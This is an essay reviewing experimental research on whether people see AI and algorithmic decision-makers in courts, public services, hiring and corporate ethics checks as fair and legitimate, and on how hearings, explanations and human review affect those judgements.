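A decision-maker is legitimate if it has the right to decide, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right. Perceived legitimacy is easy to confuse with acceptance, which means finding it permissible for the decision-maker to decide, and with procedural fairness, which concerns how it reaches its decisions.

Suppose a county uses a program to decide who gets bail. The program lets every defendant speak, applies the same published rules to everyone and shows how it weighed each fact. Residents could find this procedure fair and still think the program has no right to jail anyone, because no legislature gave it that power. A properly appointed judge who ignores the defendant has the right to decide but uses an unfair procedure. A defendant who knows that the local judges are harsh might accept the program,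 expecting a better outcome, without thinking it fair or entitled to decide.

Legal approval of risk scores has not guaranteed public acceptance. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a trial court could use a risk score without violating a defendant's right to due process, as Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) note in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about using such scores in parole decisions. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 42% found this acceptable and 56% did not.

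### A hearing before a machine

People obey the law partly because they see it as fair, so rulings from a court that seems unfair may be harder to enforce. To test whether AI judges would have this problem, Chen and colleagues had 1,710 Americans read about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail after the police found marijuana in his car, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, depending on the version. In every version, either a human or an algorithm ruled against him, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning was either easy or hard to understand.

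In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Easy-to-understand reasoning followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points.

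Chen and colleagues found no evidence that higher stakes widen the gap between human and algorithm. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund and 0.56 for the prison sentence, a difference that chance could explain. But the margin of error for that difference was about 0.45 points, nearly as large as the overall gap, so the stakes could still matter a good deal.

A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. The table gives average fairness ratings, calculated from the published regression results.

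| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing made the algorithm's procedure seem fairer, so people evidently saw some point in addressing a machine. But a hearing helped the human judge at least as much, so the gap between the two did not shrink when both held one. The "algorithmic offsetting" described by Chen and colleagues therefore works only if the machine offers something the human does not. By a rough calculation, an algorithm that gave both a hearing and an understandable decision scored about 4.4, the same as a human judge who gave neither. An AI judge might therefore compare well with a human who decides small disputes on paper, but less well with one who already listens and explains.

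The experiment did not measure perceived mind, but it did measure some related beliefs. A mediation analysis attributed 29% of the gap to a belief that the algorithm was less accurate and 27% to a belief that it considered the facts less thoroughly. It attributed only 12% to a belief that the algorithm understood John's perspective less well, and 2% to a belief that he had less of a voice. This suggests that people doubted the machine's competence more than its sympathy. However, participants answered the questions about these beliefs after rating fairness, so some may have given a lower accuracy rating to a procedure they already disliked. They also rated the algorithm as less accurate even though they had read that both deciders were highly accurate.

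### When a human has the final say

AI in American courts mostly advises judges instead of replacing them. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 people, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. According to a seminar announcement, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the judge's review was either thorough or brief. Even minimal scrutiny closed the gap.

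The researchers warn that this makes "human-washing" possible, in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. A person with only nominal control may reassure the public, then take the blame when a mistake occurs.

The human's involvement closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because adding a judge does little to reassure people who distrust judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges to AI ones, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Bonnefon and colleagues cite several studies in which the groups that felt most at risk from human bias were the least averse to machines.

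### Public services and medicine

Public agencies use algorithms for many decisions outside the courts. Teachers in Houston sued over a system whose scores the school district used to evaluate and dismiss them. *Fair governance with humans and machines*, which discusses the case, varied how much a human took part in decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Greater human oversight made the decisions seem fairer, as in the court experiments.

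People's views of what makes an algorithm fair also vary with the decision. In research that Bonnefon and colleagues review, people wanted university admissions algorithms to admit similar proportions of each demographic group. For bail, they wanted algorithms to be equally likely to wrongly flag a harmless defendant in each group, and for loans, they preferred algorithms that favoured the applicants most likely to repay. An agency therefore cannot prove its system fair by citing one general mathematical standard.

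Someone who receives a bad decision may see it differently from an onlooker. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people reacted less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves when an AI had made it, because they thought the AI was fairer than a human. Observers judging John Smith's treatment showed the opposite pattern. A rejection may be easier to accept if it seems to be based on data rather than a person's dislike. The decisions also differed, and this may be less consoling to someone who is going to jail.

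In medicine, the evidence is more about whether people prefer a human or an AI to decide than about whether they find the procedure fair. Patients often prefer human doctors because they expect an AI to overlook what is unusual about them, but they don't consider how well doctors notice it. However, in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues found that concern about unequal treatment can make algorithms more attractive. They point out that Black and low-income people are more likely to die from many diseases, and that algorithms are less likely than doctors to make biased decisions.

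These preferences leave open who should set the priorities when a treatment is scarce. A patient might trust an algorithm to rank people for a kidney transplant without favouritism, but still think only an accountable public body should decide how much age or waiting time counts.

### Why discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage

Once people know that a decision was discriminatory, their reaction depends partly on why they think it happened. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies based loosely on a hiring algorithm that Amazon developed and then scrapped. In most of them, a technology company hires almost no women because its screener, either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm, rates women lower than men. The table gives average ratings from three of the studies,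 on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The screener's prejudiced motive | 59 | 75 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company before learning of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards | 65 | 60 |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

Bigman and colleagues attribute the lower outrage to what people think motivated the decision. People see less prejudice in an algorithm that keeps rejecting women than in a manager who does the same, because an algorithm seems unable to dislike anyone. In a mediation analysis, this difference in perceived prejudice accounted for the whole difference in outrage. When a screener improved gender equality, people also praised the company less if the screener was an algorithm (42 against 51), presumably because they doubt that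 an algorithm can have good intentions.

Outrage also depended on the apparent motive. When participants read that a company hostile to women had programmed the algorithm, they were as outraged at it as at a human (5.8 out of 7 for both). When the programmers worked for an egalitarian company, outrage at the algorithm fell to 5.0. Some of the higher outrage may have been anger at the sexist company itself. Ignorance about AI probably does not explain why people are less outraged at algorithms than at humans, because among 155 Norwegian technology workers, that difference was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

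The evidence for lower outrage at the algorithm's discrimination is fairly strong, though the size of the difference varies. In two of the studies, the researchers recruited more people after an initial sample showed no significant difference, which makes a false positive more likely. But five further studies found the same effect. In one of these, with about 1,500 people in the UK, the effect was small overall, clear among men and only borderline among women, the group the algorithm had harmed.

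The evidence about the company is weaker. Outrage at the company rose less when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, but only because people had already objected to the company using an algorithm to screen applicants. They ended up at least as outraged as those who read about a human. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, also indicates that people do not hold public organisations less responsible when an algorithm discriminates.

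The liability result is also narrower than it seems, because participants judged a claim of intentional discrimination, which requires prejudiced intent under American law. Those who saw no such intent had good reason to side with the company. They might have decided differently under a rule based only on harm.

Anger at injustice leads people to punish it and organise against it. A seemingly mindless system could therefore attract less protest than a prejudiced manager for the same harm, even though one algorithm can reject far more applicants than one manager. Bigman and colleagues did not measure protest, and people do sometimes protest against algorithms, as Stanford doctors did when they chanted against one. The milder reaction is not necessarily a mistake, since malice makes a wrong worse. But a woman denied a job by a biased program loses as much as one denied it by a sexist manager,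 and she may find fewer people willing to object on her behalf.

### Enforcing rules that others have made

The belief that machines have no motives of their own can also make people view them more favourably. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding what is right from "moral compliance", which means upholding rules that someone else has already set. For example, a clothing company might use an AI to check whether its suppliers comply with an existing ban on forced labour, without asking it whether forced labour is wrong.

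In four of their five studies, participants read about a company that put either an AI or a human in charge of such checks. They were somewhat more willing to buy athletic shoes when an AI did the checking (4.88 out of 7, compared with 4.53), and results were similar for milk and T-shirts. For a bank, the researchers combined willingness to become a customer with how appropriate the arrangement seemed, and the AI's advantage was larger (5.24 against 4.21). People suspected the bank's AI of fewer ulterior motives than a human in the same role, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

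But the companies paid their executives according to profit, and the human enforcer in the shoe study was one of those executives. An independent inspector might have done as well as the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues also tested the proposed explanation directly, expecting the AI's advantage to disappear if people read that the enforcer had previously put money before ethics. Both enforcers lost support, but the AI kept its lead of about 0.3 points. This result does not confirm the explanation, but it does not refute it either, because people still suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives than the human.

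The fifth study compared enforcing rules with making them. Its 302 participants rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, using a slider from 0 (completely favouring the human) to 100 (completely favouring the AI). The average was 46.9 for enforcing existing labour standards and 34.5 for defining them. So people accept AI more readily as an enforcer of moral rules than as a source of them. The average for enforcement was statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so participants did not prefer AI to a human even in that role.

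Participants' explanations differed in the same way. When the job was to enforce the standards, 35% mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% when it was to set them. Participants were more likely to say that moral decisions need a human because they involve emotion, subjectivity or complexity when the job was setting the standards (52%) than when it was enforcing them (33%). In practice, the two jobs overlap. Even someone enforcing a clear ban on forced labour may have to decide whether a worker who owes money to a recruiter is free to leave.

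### Which design choices help?

There is little evidence that making a machine seem human makes its decisions more acceptable, and it may lead people to suspect bad motives. Bigman and colleagues described their hiring algorithm to some participants as a mathematical process and to others as "just like a human being", with its own tastes and opinions. The human-like version seemed more prejudiced (60 against 46 out of 100), but outrage was 52 in both cases. The researchers suggest that seeming more prejudiced increased outrage, while seeming human offset this by encouraging trust and forgiveness. HealthComp's expressive voice did not clearly raise acceptance either.

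Explanations have better support. In both experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants rated decisions as fairer when told that the reasoning was easy to follow. They did not see an explanation, so the finding shows that people value being told that a decision is clear, and a misleading explanation might please them just as much. People also overestimate how well they understand human doctors, according to research cited by Bonnefon and colleagues, which may lead them to demand more clarity from a machine than they get from a person.

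An explanation is most useful when it helps someone challenge the decision. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base the right to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a ruling. A defendant who is told that a program refused him bail because he missed a court date can point out that he was in hospital that day, but he has nothing to correct if he is told only that he is a flight risk.

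Being able to appeal to a human would probably also make a decision seem more legitimate, but the evidence is indirect. The court experiments tested human review of a recommendation before the decision, whereas the affected person starts an appeal afterwards. Minimal review also reassures people, so public approval cannot show whether the reviewer does anything useful. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning responsibility when AI discriminates against job applicants* argues that oversight is real only when someone can challenge, override or explain the system, and that a person who can only approve its output is "evidence of process, not accountability".

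Naming an accountable party has the least direct evidence behind it, since none of these experiments varied whether people knew who would answer for a decision. The programmer study shows that people consider who is behind an algorithm. This can be dangerous, because the egalitarian company's good reputation reduced outrage at an algorithm that discriminated just as much. Naming someone is most useful if that person has the authority to correct the decision or withdraw the system. Rejected applicants would then know whom to approach, which matters even if the public's fairness ratings do not change.

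### Is it manipulative to give a machine a seeming mind?

Suppose a court gives its bail program a warm voice that says, "I understand how hard this is for your family." A defendant may accept the ruling more easily because he feels understood. If the program neither understands nor cares, the court has won his acceptance with a false impression about something that matters to him. He also learns nothing from the voice about whether the ruling is accurate or whether he could appeal. On this argument, the design is manipulative because it bypasses his judgment instead of giving him a reason to accept the decision.

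Telling people that they are speaking to a machine may not stop them from treating it like a person. Chen and colleagues describe research in which people applied social rules to computers even while recognising that the rules did not apply. For instance, they rated a computer more gently when that computer asked for the evaluation, and they responded well to its flattery.

The strongest reply is that no presentation is neutral. A cold, numerical interface also encourages beliefs about a machine's mind, including the belief that it has no biases. Participants rated the algorithm that discriminated twice as objective as the human who did the same thing (51 versus 25 out of 100), and that impression can protect an unjust system from criticism. Human courts also use robes and ceremony to win respect. If designers must create some impression, a friendly manner that helps a nervous defendant explain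 himself seems better than a blank screen that intimidates him.

This reply justifies a conversational manner, but not pretended sympathy. Clear questions and a patient tone help the defendant present his case, even if he knows why the designers chose them, but a claim to share his distress loses its effect once he stops believing it. The reply also implies a duty, missing from the original argument, to correct the impression that a machine without feelings must be impartial.

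### Who may hand over the decision?

Even if a procedure is honest and fair, a machine may not be entitled to use it. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because it lets the affected party participate by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Chen and colleagues observe that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms if a machine cannot respond to reasons. Their participants thought an algorithm's procedure was fairer when it included a hearing, but this does not show that the algorithm could consider a person's arguments in the way Fuller had in mind.

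The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposes a more practical standard, that AI judges need only be as fair as human ones. This sensibly answers the complaint that machines are imperfect, but it doesn't address where a judge's authority comes from. Paar (2026) argues that accommodating AI judges would require radically rethinking the judiciary's role in democratic societies. Even if a legislature authorised an AI to decide bail, citizens could still dispute whether the legislature had the right to give that power away.

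It also matters whether a machine is completing a task or governing people, and a bail decision involves both. Estimating the chance that a defendant will flee is a task, and a machine may do it better than a judge. Deciding how high that chance must be before the state may jail someone who has not been convicted is part of governing.
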